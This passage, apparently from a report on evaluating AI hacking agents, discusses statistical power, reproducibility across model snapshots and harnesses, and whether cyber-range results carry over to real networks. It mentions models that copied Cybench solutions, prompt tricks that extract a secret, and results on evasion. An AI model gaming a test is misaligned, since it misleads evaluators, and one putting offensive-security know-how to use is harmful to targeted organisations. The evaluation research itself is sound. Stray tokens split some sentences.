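Five runs per model also give little evidence of which of two models is better at a single task. In a standard exact test, four successes against none just reaches the usual 5% significance level, but three against none does not. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model on each target, which gives a good chance of detecting a gap as large as 75% against 35%, and close to 100 runs for medium-sized gaps. For a small gap, such as true success rates of 56% and 61%, a tester would need about 1,500 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

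Five runs per task are more informative when the results are averaged over many tasks. With 15 tasks, five runs on each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points between two models on those tasks, if most tasks are either easy or hard for both. If success rates are near 50% on every task, the difference has to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection. With several hundred unrelated tasks, one run on each can be enough for a good estimate of the average success rate, though not of the rate on any one task.

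Short tasks may need fewer repeats than long ones. *ARIA* (2026) repeated six automated tests of car infotainment systems five times each. Tests with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable, mostly because some runs stopped before reaching a verdict. Runs of a 32-step cyber range have many more chances to diverge, and repeating them also costs more.

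A tester with a limited budget could run every task a few times and save the remaining runs for tasks where the result matters most, such as a dangerous attack that has failed every time so far. The tester should fix the number of extra runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the score looks good biases it upwards. Reporting only the best pass also inflates the score. On the 15 easy and hard tasks in the example above, the best of five passes would score about nine points above the agent's true average on those tasks.

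## Can another team repeat the result?

Running an agent many times shows a team how much its own score varies by chance. To repeat the result, another team needs the same model snapshot, settings, harness, testbed, budget and scorer. One team might report a 60% success rate on Lantern, and a second team might get 20% a year later. The first team may have made a mistake, but the developer may also have changed the model, or a software update may have fixed the website's flaw.

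Many attempts to repeat a study fail because the second team can't run the experiment. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, began with 85 conference papers from 2024 that experimented with language models. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but the code and data were usable for only five. The team reran these five studies, most of them 30 times, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. In two of the studies, most figures fell within that range, but in the other three, most or all fell outside it.

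One of the three had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. The original paper did not specify the GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and that choice may explain the gap. Even a match can be weak evidence that a result is repeatable. In a study of vulnerability detection, about two thirds of the published figures fell within the range of the 30 reruns, but one measure of precision varied from 50% to 82%, so almost any plausible figure for it would have matched.

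Security research has similar problems. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined 104 papers in which language models reproduce, exploit or repair known flaws, and found publicly available materials for 59. Two other sets were online at the first check, but their anonymous peer-review links expired before Chen could download them. Chen then tried to run the software from 18 papers. Ten packages ran as published and an eleventh ran after a small repair. Five of the seven that failed were attack systems: PentestGPT, AutoPT, VulnBot, ReaperAI and PentestAgent.

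Other teams might still be able to run these systems. Chen allowed only small repairs, and two packages caused trouble because their authors had prepared them for a different installation tool. Peng and colleagues did get versions of PentestGPT and VulnBot to work for their comparison of harnesses. However, a package passed Chen's test if it ran to the end, whether or not it produced the published score.

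### Which model was it?

Developers often sell a model under a general name, such as "gpt-4o-mini", which points to one dated snapshot. If the developer later points the name to a newer snapshot, the next run uses a different model even though the tester has changed nothing. An unannounced change of this kind is called a silent update. Testers can ask for the dated snapshot instead. OpenAI promises not to change such snapshots in ways that affect their output, though Angermeir and colleagues point out that it is unclear how well the company keeps this promise.

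Evertz and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed did not identify their model exactly. To see how much this can matter, they repeated an experiment whose model had been reported only as "GPT-4". The task was to detect hate speech in tweets about vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. They gave the same tweets to three models from the GPT-4 family.

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
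|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. The first snapshot found 128 of the hateful tweets, the second 64 and the third 96. The two later snapshots applied a stricter definition of hate. For example, gpt-4.1 rated an abusive tweet about unvaccinated people as toxic but not as hatred of a group.

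This experiment shows that a vague model name can hide a large difference, but not how large the difference would be in a hacking test. The three models were also separate products, which OpenAI sold as GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues tried to trick different snapshots of the same product into revealing a secret. The tricks worked 4.6% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. They worked at most 1% of the time on three snapshots of GPT-4o, so a new snapshot doesn't always make a large difference.

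Even careful reports can fail to fully identify the model. Erdem's study of 400 attacks, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, is easier to repeat than most because Erdem published the harness, the target's configuration and every log. The report also lists the exact model names that the harness sent to each provider, but two, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, have no date.

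### Models that disappear

Developers withdraw old snapshots, usually after deprecating them. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company shut down gpt-4-0125-preview in March 2026 and plans to shut down gpt-4-0613 on 23 October. The third snapshot in the hate-speech experiment, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is due to be shut down on 14 January 2027, 21 months after the date in its name. After that, outsiders will not be able to repeat the experiment unless OpenAI sells them dedicated access, which it may do in some cases.

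Models used to check older work are also shut down. At least four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran depended on gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which had the same October shutdown date. GPT-5 and o3, which CAISI found had copied solutions to Cybench challenges, are due to be shut down on 11 December 2026.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. In November 2026, it announced that it would retire gpt-5.5-cyber-preview and recommended replacing it with "The most capable cyber model available to you." Two teams with different access rights could follow that advice and test different models.

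Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. The company has promised to preserve the weights, so it could rerun an old test itself, but this does not give anyone else access to them.

Some versions of a model are never open to everyone. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, introduced in August 2026. Developers and government institutes also often test versions without the usual safeguards. A second team may not be able to get these versions, and without them it can't check whether the reported results are accurate.

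Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but the copies in use can differ. Many people use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 16 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 8 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many desktop graphics cards. Quantisation rounds the weights slightly, which can change the model's answers. In tests by Evertz and colleagues, how well open-weight models resisted manipulation depended on the level of quantisation and on who had supplied the quantised version.

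An open-weight model's files can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft updated its small model Phi-3-mini without renaming it, though it documented the change and published scores for both versions. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the level of quantisation and the commit hash, a code that identifies an exact version of a set of files. For closed models, they ask for the snapshot and the date of access.

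### Harness, settings, budget and scorer

A harness can change while keeping its name, just as a model can. PentestGPT once relied on a human operator. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reports that the current version builds on Anthropic's Claude Code and doesn't work with other companies' models. Yet the version Peng and colleagues tested ran on DeepSeek's model. If a paper names "PentestGPT" as its baseline without a version number, the baseline could be any of these versions.

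Authors often don't report their settings. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed, 50 reported their prompts and 29 reported the temperature. Prompts can also be lost if they are stored with a provider. OpenAI scheduled its service for reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so readers may no longer be able to retrieve a stored prompt that a paper cites but doesn't print.

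A budget in dollars buys a different number of tokens when the model's developer changes its prices. If the price per token halves, a cap of $2.10 pays for runs twice as long, and the score may rise even though the agent is no better. A limit in tokens avoids this problem when both teams use the same model.

The scorer may also be a service. OpenAI planned to close its Evals platform, where developers kept tests and the graders that marked them, on the same day as the prompts. Where a language model judges the runs, its provider may retire that snapshot too. A second team can then have the original agent, target and even traces, but still get a different score because it has to use a new judge.

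### Rebuilding the testbed

A testbed may be unavailable because its builders never released it, or because the commercial training platform that hosted it has since changed it. Access can also cost money. Happe and Cito note in their review that only premium customers of Hack The Box can use its retired machines.

Downloadable machines avoid these problems but may contain unlisted flaws. One study in the review used metasploitable2, a practice machine, and described the kinds of attack the machine included. Published walkthroughs of it include other kinds. If an agent finds eight of a machine's ten listed flaws, its reported coverage will be 80%, but if the machine also has five unlisted flaws, the true figure is 53%.

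Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice version of a company's Windows network, has dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. Happe and Cito can therefore count the accounts and machines that an agent takes over, but can't calculate what share of the flaws it found. Two agents could take over the same number of accounts by quite different routes. Anyone may download GOAD, but running it requires five Windows servers, at least 32 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of disk space.

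The second team also has to repeat the baseline, which is hard if it depended on a human tester or operator. A scanner such as ZAP is easier to repeat, but Happe and Cito point out that the paper has to name the scanner's plugins and rule sets.

### Public tasks leak and private tasks can't be checked

Publishing the whole testbed would solve most of these problems, but models will eventually train on it. If Lantern's builder publishes the website and its solution, another team can discover that the flag was left in a public file, but the next model may learn the solution. Keeping Lantern private makes a leak less likely, but outsiders then have to trust that the website has no such shortcut and that the scorer works.

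A benchmark can be partly public. CVE-Bench has published its 40 challenges but, according to Chen, official solutions for only one of them. This leaves less for a model to memorise but makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the other 39 can be solved. When Chen ran an official solution, it failed the benchmark's own check. Chen's set-up may have caused the failure, but outsiders could not have noticed the problem without the solution.

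The choice between publishing a test and keeping it private is hardest for dangerous abilities. A private range can stay useful for several generations of models, and the institute that owns it can compare them under the same rules. AISI, for example, still uses 70 of its 96 short tasks to compare new models with old ones. But a university group can't download the tasks to check the scores AISI reports.

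### Several evaluators with the same tasks

One compromise is to share private tasks with a few trusted evaluators. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US centre CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights.

The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and The Last Ones, AISI's private range. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts.

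Other teams with access to the models can repeat the ExploitBench part, although the institutes tested the closed US models with safeguards disabled. Only teams that have the range can repeat the rest. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests on it and estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench alone. NIST gives that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

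A joint assessment lets two institutes examine the same set-up and agree on what the results mean, which is better than relying on one. But the published assessment contains a single set of results, so it doesn't show how much the institutes' results would have differed if they had worked separately. They also shared the tasks, so if The Last Ones had an accidental shortcut, both could accept the same inflated score. A joint assessment would be more informative if each institute first ran the shared tasks with its own harness and then let the other check the tasks and traces for faults.

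### Published traces

Logs allow outsiders to check part of a result without the testbed or the model. With *Cochise*, a 630-line harness, Happe and Cito released logs of attacks on GOAD that include the prompts, the model's replies, the commands, the network's responses and token counts. A separate program replays a run on screen without carrying out the attack, so a student without five Windows servers can see how an agent took over an account and look for shortcuts.

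Anyone can rescore published traces under different rules, even after the model has been withdrawn. But the traces don't show what the agent would do in another run, and readers have to trust that the team released the failures as well as the successes. Publishing traces from a private testbed also reveals its tasks and often their solutions, so it is best to publish traces only from public testbeds or from private tasks that the tester no longer needs.

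### An open-weight model as a fixed reference

A second team could also find out what has changed by running an open-weight model alongside the closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers can't change or retire. For this comparison, both teams have to run the open-weight model with the same files, quantisation level and software.

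Suppose the first team measured 60% for a closed model on Lantern and 30% for the reference, and the second team got 40% and 30%, with enough runs that chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the reference scored the same both times, the closed model has probably changed or begun to refuse more often. If the reference had also dropped, say to 10%, the second team should first suspect the website, the harness or the budget.

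The comparison isn't foolproof, because a change of harness can help one model and hurt another, as Peng and colleagues found with Gemini and DeepSeek. The reference model also has to succeed some of the time. Kimi K3 already scores zero in tests that only count whether the agent runs its own code, so its scores there couldn't reveal a harder set-up.

Cost is rarely an obstacle. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro as a reference would therefore add about $12 to the cost of ten Claude Opus 4.6 runs, which is about $850.

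### Repeating a test and confirming its conclusion

Angermeir and colleagues quote the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, which calls a result reproducible if another team gets it with the original team's materials, and replicable if another team gets it with materials it has developed independently. Rerunning the agent on Lantern would test reproducibility. Running it on a new website built with the same kind of weakness would test replicability, and success there would be better evidence that the agent can exploit that kind of weakness.

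A rerun can repeat the original mistake. Chen examined a published collection of 102 attacks on known flaws, with scripts that check whether each attack worked. Chen reran some of the attacks on repaired versions of the software, where they should have failed. In 20 of the 30 cases with a verdict, the sign of success still appeared. One script was supposed to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but instead passed an empty value to one of the library's functions, which crashes repaired versions too. Any team that reran this script would see the crash and could report a success.

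The figure of 20 may be too high, because some old systems had no repair available from the usual source, so the "repaired" version may still have had the flaw. The scoring script also recorded a successful attack as a failure. The attack used Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java library, to run the attacker's code, but the script was looking for a file that the attack never created.

The Kimi K3 assessment offers some evidence of the second kind, since it used two tests that require different skills, writing exploits for a browser engine and moving through a company network. Kimi K3 ranked above GLM-5.2 and below the leading US models on both, which supports the ranking better than a second run of either test would. Exact figures are less likely to hold when the test changes. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it matched one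 from almost seven months earlier.

When two tests disagree, it is hard to know whether one team made a mistake or the tests measure different abilities. Rerunning each test can help to settle this, so the original materials are worth keeping even after someone builds a better test. When the original models have been retired, though, a new test on newer models is often the only option. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, outsiders won't be able to repeat that model's part of the CTFusion experiment, but they can still enter newer models in new contests and see whether those models also do worse there than on old challenges.

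## Do results on test systems carry over to real targets?

Suppose several teams repeat the Lantern test, check each other's traces and agree that the agent breaks in 60% of the time. A company that runs a real members' website would want to know whether the agent could break into its site too. A researcher might ask whether other models could do the same, and an insurer might ask whether the figure will still hold next year. Each question requires a different inference, and evidence that supports one may be useless for the others.

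In the earlier notation, the test estimates *p*(*W*, *H*, *T*, *B*) for one set of weights *W*, harness *H*, target *T* and budget *B*. The company keeps the same agent but changes the target, the researcher changes the weights, and the insurer may see all four change within the year.

The company's question is about external validity, and a test with good construct validity may still do little to answer it. For example, a simulated network without alarms can be a good measure of whether an agent can get from one machine to the next, but it provides no evidence about a company whose staff watch for intruders. If a report calls the score "ability to attack companies", the report also has a problem with construct validity, because the test measured only part of that ability.

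### What test systems leave out

Anyone who attacks a CTF challenge knows that it has a solution. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, a 2025 analysis of benchmarks by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, points out that the organisers make these challenges vulnerable on purpose and include explicit hints, which real attackers rarely get. An agent at Lantern can keep working on the login page because there must be a way in somewhere. On a real website most leads go nowhere, and part of an attacker's skill is deciding when to give up.

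Most challenges also end where a real break-in would begin. Missotten and colleagues cite industry reports that intruders often get in with known flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive emails, and then move through the network for days. To see how much of this later work benchmarks cover, they compared six benchmarks with the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. The table gives the approximate share of each benchmark's tasks.

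| Benchmark | Getting in | Four kinds of work after getting in | Lateral movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| GOAD | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% |

The four kinds of work are keeping access, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines (lateral movement) and collecting data. Missotten and colleagues contrast the low figures for lateral movement with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on it. That estimate comes from a security firm's 2016 white paper that is no longer online, and it measures share of time rather than share of tasks. The categories are also unfair to GOAD, whose attacks take place inside a company network, because 80% of its tasks involve finding accounts and passwords, which count in neither of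 the two main columns. The zeros are more informative, because an agent could get full marks on NYU CTF Bench without moving from one machine to another.

MHBench's ten networks, each with 25 to 50 machines, come closest to a company's network in size. But none of those machines runs Windows, which most companies use to manage their staff's accounts.

Happe and Cito found no live opponent in any benchmark they reviewed. The AI Security Institute says the ranges it used to test Mythos Preview also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This can matter a great deal in a long attack. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and shutting out the attacker at each one, the chance of completing it is 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%. An agent that always finished the undefended range would then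 fail in about four out of five real attacks. With a 1% chance per step, it would still succeed about 72% of the time. Nobody can tell from the undefended range which detection rate is more realistic, or whether the agent would behave more quietly if it knew that someone was watching.

Mistakes also matter less in a test. If an agent crashes Lantern, the tester restores the site from a copy before the next run. A crash on a live site could lead an engineer to find and fix the flaw.

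Finally, test networks usually have little background activity. On a live network, employees log in, backups run and files change, which gives an attacker more to sift through but also more activity to hide behind. Employees also create openings by reusing passwords or clicking on links. Missotten and colleagues note that tricking employees is hard to simulate reliably. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes one attempt, a private benchmark with simulated employees, some easier to trick than others, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Irregular concedes that no simulation can fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of a working company.

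### When the real target is easier

Some of these differences make a test harder than reality. A test builder who wants an agent to use one flaw has to remove all the others, whereas a real network may have forgotten servers and old passwords that nobody has removed. Testers also cap the agent's budget, which can hide much of what it could do on a range.

Attackers can also choose their targets. An agent that could get into only 2% of company networks would look weak in a test on one typical network, but a criminal who tried it on 1,000 companies could expect about 20 break-ins.

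Some evidence comes from real systems. Missotten and colleagues report that XBOW, a commercial penetration-testing agent, reached first place in 2025 on the leaderboards of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report flaws. The ranking shows skill at finding flaws in live software, but XBOW's work did not include moving through a network after finding a flaw.

Other evidence comes from accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent could have done this even if it had failed on a difficult puzzle.

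Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) also used several models to look for faulty settings in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. AISI reports that the search found several real problems, including a flaw nobody had planted that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI's engineers and security staff directed the search, so the exercise doesn't show that an outsider with the same models would have found the flaw.

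### Ability is only one part of risk

Even an accurate measure of what an agent can do to real targets would not show how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard and estimating its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will want to use the ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that this depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, lets attackers reach more victims, reduces the skill they need or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, and on whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

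Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Although language models write such messages well, the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Another group recorded a sharp fall in phishing attacks in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing.

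Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are has poor construct validity for this kind of fraud, because it measures a quality these scammers avoid.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email, and a steady total could hide a change in how criminals write. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves mention that attackers may simply be slow to adopt new tools.

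Events in 2026 support that last possibility for hacking. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-driven attacks increase markedly since September. The attackers exploited only old weaknesses, using harnesses that security professionals had built for authorised tests, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

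This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view that cost and ease of use drive adoption. The attacks did not depend on the abilities that the hardest tests measure, so a tester who followed only the top scores could have missed the change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also made the reassuring claim that attackers were making little use of these tools, but the attacks show how quickly such a claim can go out of date.

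### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Testers have responded to such criticism by making their targets more realistic. AISI's range The Last Ones is far from an isolated puzzle, with 32 steps, but it simulates a small, weakly defended company. The attack starts with access to the network, and AISI built a route through it for the agent to find. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

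AISI rightly concluded from the first result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access.

The Zero Energy range, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is much closer to a well-run network. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a threat-modelled network with no planted attack route. Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone might attack a system, so that its designers can block the likely routes. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

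GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the test infrastructure ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A useful comparison would be with the time human attackers need to get through the same network. Some news reports instead compared the run with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. Thesis9 also reports that AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

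Successes on Zero Energy are more informative because it has no planted route. An agent has to find a weakness that the designers did not intend and the reviewers did not remove, whereas on The Last Ones it finds a path that was designed to be found. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

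A model may fail a test like this only because no route exists. AISI could not have ruled this out by testing Sol alone, but Astra's successes show that there was a way through. AISI notes that Sol might have found one with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### What Zero Energy's result leaves out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The results therefore describe the model's abilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI has since released the model with stricter limits on help with hacking.

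A misconfiguration also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network. The 23 successes therefore don't establish that Astra can break in from outside. They are still relevant to judging the danger to companies, since many real intruders begin with a stolen password. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version of the range.

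Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no staff who could notice an intruder and respond. The median runs lasted 15 and 43 hours, which would have given such staff plenty of time. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gives an agent less to search through but also fewer ways in.

The NCSC's reading takes account of most of these limits. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards, and thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. The evidence supports this claim about some company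 networks better than the stronger one about hardened organisations. The Astra models got through a network better designed than many companies' own, so the main doubts are whether they would be detected and whether they could get in from outside.

### Attacks on real products

Irregular tests agents on real products, which avoids the question of how realistic a simulation is. Its benchmark FrontierCyber gives an agent current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that the testers can verify, such as running code on a database server. Irregular built FrontierCyber because many existing benchmarks rely on documented flaws, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The agent may use a known flaw if the product has one, but sometimes has to discover a new one.

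Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on FrontierCyber, the Atomic Challenges (22 short, separate tasks) and CyScenarioBench (ten long scenarios).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, network attack | 94% | 100% |
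| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular set the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and below the Elite level they don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So a company can't assume a product is safe from these models just because an expert would expect it to be hard to attack.

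The table also gives some idea of how much isolated tasks can mislead. Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts at short network attacks but in only 27% at full scenarios. Accumulated errors could explain Sol's drop, since 21 independent steps, each with a 94% chance of success, would all succeed about 27% of the time. But they can't explain why Astra succeeded at every attempt on the short attacks and still failed 41% of the time on the scenarios, unless the short tasks were too few to reveal its true error rate. The scenarios therefore probably require something that the short tasks don't test, such as deciding what to do next.

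A model that does well on separate tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores on those tasks suggest. Irregular argues in its description of CyScenarioBench that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the risk because they conceal this failure, but concealing it would make them overestimate the risk.

Evasion hardly changed between the two models, although nearly everything else improved. This result comes from a small number of tasks, but it is directly relevant to Zero Energy, where nobody was watching. A model can become much better at getting through a network without becoming any better at hiding.

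During the tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in real products, so these findings don't depend on how closely a test system resembles a real one. It wrote an exploit for a flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, which gave it control with the server program's rights. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. An attacker would still have to reach a vulnerable database server over a network or get the app onto someone's phone.

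Tests on real software can also use unrealistic conditions. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web page code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox on an ordinary user's machine.

Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but compromised Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run. These results are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so comparing such claims requires looking at the targets. A network with good controls can still have a gap between two machines, while a single product that its maker has spent years protecting may have far fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit.

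### From one model to another

Evertz and colleagues found the surrogate fallacy, drawing conclusions about models that nobody tested, in almost half of the papers they reviewed. Zero Energy shows how badly this can mislead. A team that tested only Sol could have concluded from correct data that language models can't get through a well-designed network, but the results of another model from the same company would have refuted this.

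A team can show that language models in general can't do a task only if every relevant model fails at it, or if there is reason to expect the untested models to fail too. Missotten and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models and attack frameworks commonly struggled with attacks across several machines. They cited MHBench, where models had minimal success, and Happe and Cito's work on GOAD, where models often pursued pointless strategies and lost track of what they had found. This was a reasonable description of those models, but as a claim about language models in general it was out of date by April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones.

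OpenAI also sells a newer model called GPT-6.2 Sol. Despite the similar names, the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy are not evidence about the newer model.

Forecasts about open-weight models need a similar inference. The NCSC expects that during 2027 these models will match the abilities seen on Zero Energy, because AISI's results suggest they trail the best closed models by four to six months. AISI is more cautious about its figures. It measured the gap before the recent jumps in ability, and says the measurement can't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

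Kimi K3's results partly support both positions. Its one success on The Last Ones came only about three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's, but it never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench. An open-weight model can therefore catch up in one skill while still far behind in another.

A finding that has held for varied models is more likely to hold for untested ones. Lee and colleagues, for instance, found that all three models they tested, each from a different company, did worse in live contests than on old challenges. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a fourth model from that period would also do worse, though not necessarily by the same amount. Tests on several versions of one company's model give much weaker grounds for a claim about other companies' models.

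### Why RAND's two studies disagree

The research organisation RAND reached very different conclusions about the same set of CTF challenges within a year. In its first study, people attempted the challenges, some with the help of AI. RAND was measuring uplift, the difference that AI makes to what a person can achieve:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

The participants included novices and people with technical training, some of them in security. They had up to eight hours and could use the best models of August 2025 as chatbots. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

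The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, appeared in June 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

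| | First study | Study of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | People, some with a chatbot | An agent, with minimal human help |
| Models | The best of August 2025 | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| What RAND measured | The difference AI made to people | Whether the agent succeeded |
| Result | No significant uplift | The agent solved every challenge |

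Better models may not explain the whole change in conclusions, because RAND also replaced the chatbot with an agent. An agent runs commands, interprets error messages and decides what to do next. A chatbot's user has to do all of this by hand, and a novice can go wrong at any step even if the advice is good.

The published results are compatible with either cause. To separate the two, RAND could run the August 2025 models as agents on the same challenges, and give the newer models to new participants as chatbots. If the older models also solved every challenge as agents, the first study's result was already a poor guide to the danger when RAND obtained it. If they failed, the models must have improved.

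The AI may have helped even though the first result was "no statistically significant uplift". Suppose 20% of 40 people succeeded without AI, and 25% of another 40 succeeded with it. The uplift would be five percentage points, with a standard error of about nine, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The second study had no novice participants, so it did not measure uplift. RAND's claim that such attacks are now within reach of novices relies on the assumption that a novice could install Claude Code and use it as the researchers did. The claim seems plausible for the harder challenges, which people had almost never solved, even with a chatbot. An agent that always solves them would make a large difference to anyone who could operate it. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people may still find installation daunting, but expects this obstacle to shrink.

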